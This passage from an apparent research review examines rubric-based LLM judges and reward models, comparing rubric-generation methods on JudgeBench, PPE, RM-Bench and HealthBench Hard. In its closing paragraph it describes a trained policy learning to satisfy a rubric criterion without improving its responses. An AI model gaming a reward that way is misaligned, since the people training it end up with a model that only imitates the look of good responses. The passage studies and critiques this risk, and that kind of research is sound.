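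These are the results with GPT-4o as the judge. PPE contains choices made by people in ordinary chats:

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made GPT-4o do worse than guessing on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties may be another cause, because two responses scored by adding up yes-or-no answers often get the same total, so neither wins. If so, splitting criteria helps partly because a longer rubric produces fewer ties.

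The score also depends heavily on the sample responses. It was 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o wrote all the JudgeBench responses in this test and often got the problems wrong, while Gemini is better at solving them. A rubric written after reading Gemini's solutions may contain the right answer, so the judge only has to look for it. Much of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model's knowledge rather than from better criteria.

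Shen and colleagues report that these rubrics raised a Qwen3 policy's reward by up to 160% during training, while other rubrics raised it by 10% to 20%. Those percentages aren't comparable, because each run measured reward with its own rubric. The results on HealthBench Hard are better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria. There, the 4-billion-parameter policy gained 5.5 points in accuracy and 12.5 in completeness.

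### Reasons or rationalizations

OpenRubrics keeps a rubric if judging with it reproduces the preference label, and Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW reward the rubric generator for producing rubrics that do this. Such a rubric predicts which response was preferred, but it may not capture why.

Suppose an annotator preferred response A about the blue sky because response B gives a false cause. A rubric based on giving the correct cause would favor A, but so would one based on restrained tone, since B is livelier. Both would pass the OpenRubrics filter. The model that writes the rubric is shown which response won and can find merit in almost any response. If the annotator had chosen B by mistake, a rubric based on warmth might have passed too.

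Training the generator on prompts alone removes some of these rationalizations. A reason that fits only one pair is hard to predict from the prompt, so the generator mostly learns reasons that recur across many pairs. But biases also recur, so if annotators or scalar models often prefer longer responses, the generator can learn to include thoroughness as a criterion whether or not the user needs it. The filter that compares GPT-4o with Llama 3 8B has a similar problem, because it rejects any criterion on which the smaller model did better, even one that people would agree with.

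Requiring evidence makes it harder to invent a difference. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a large Qwen model compare the two responses in detail, quoting the relevant text for each point, before it writes the rubric. The paper then trains an 8-billion-parameter generator on 3,000 such examples. An untrained judge of the same size scored 81.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench using the generator's rubrics. But a real difference between two responses may not be the reason one was preferred. The generator also reads both responses, so it could pick a winner first and write criteria to match. Some of the judge's accuracy would then come from the generator's choice.

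Liu and colleagues also deleted criteria at random from existing training rubrics and retrained the judge. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, changed by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. The judge may also recognize the better response largely without the rubric. Either way, a criterion's presence in the rubric is weak evidence that it affected the verdict.

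EnGRICH has a better check because it compares the judge's critique with reasons that people gave. A much smaller share of critiques was unreliable when the reward included Keypoint-F1. But for the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the generator again learns only from verdicts. This is a concern because, in STEP-GRM's experiments, training on the verdict alone made a judge's criteria match the annotators' reasons less often. Human critiques are an imperfect standard, since annotators also explain their choices afterwards and may not know what influenced them.

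A criterion that only correlates with quality may be good enough for ranking ordinary responses, but it is riskier in policy training, because the policy can learn to meet the criterion without improving the response. Researchers could test a criterion by editing responses to meet it, changing as little else as possible, and asking people whether they prefer the edited versions. If people have no preference, the criterion describes what winning responses tend to look like, and a policy trained on it will learn to imitate their appearance.
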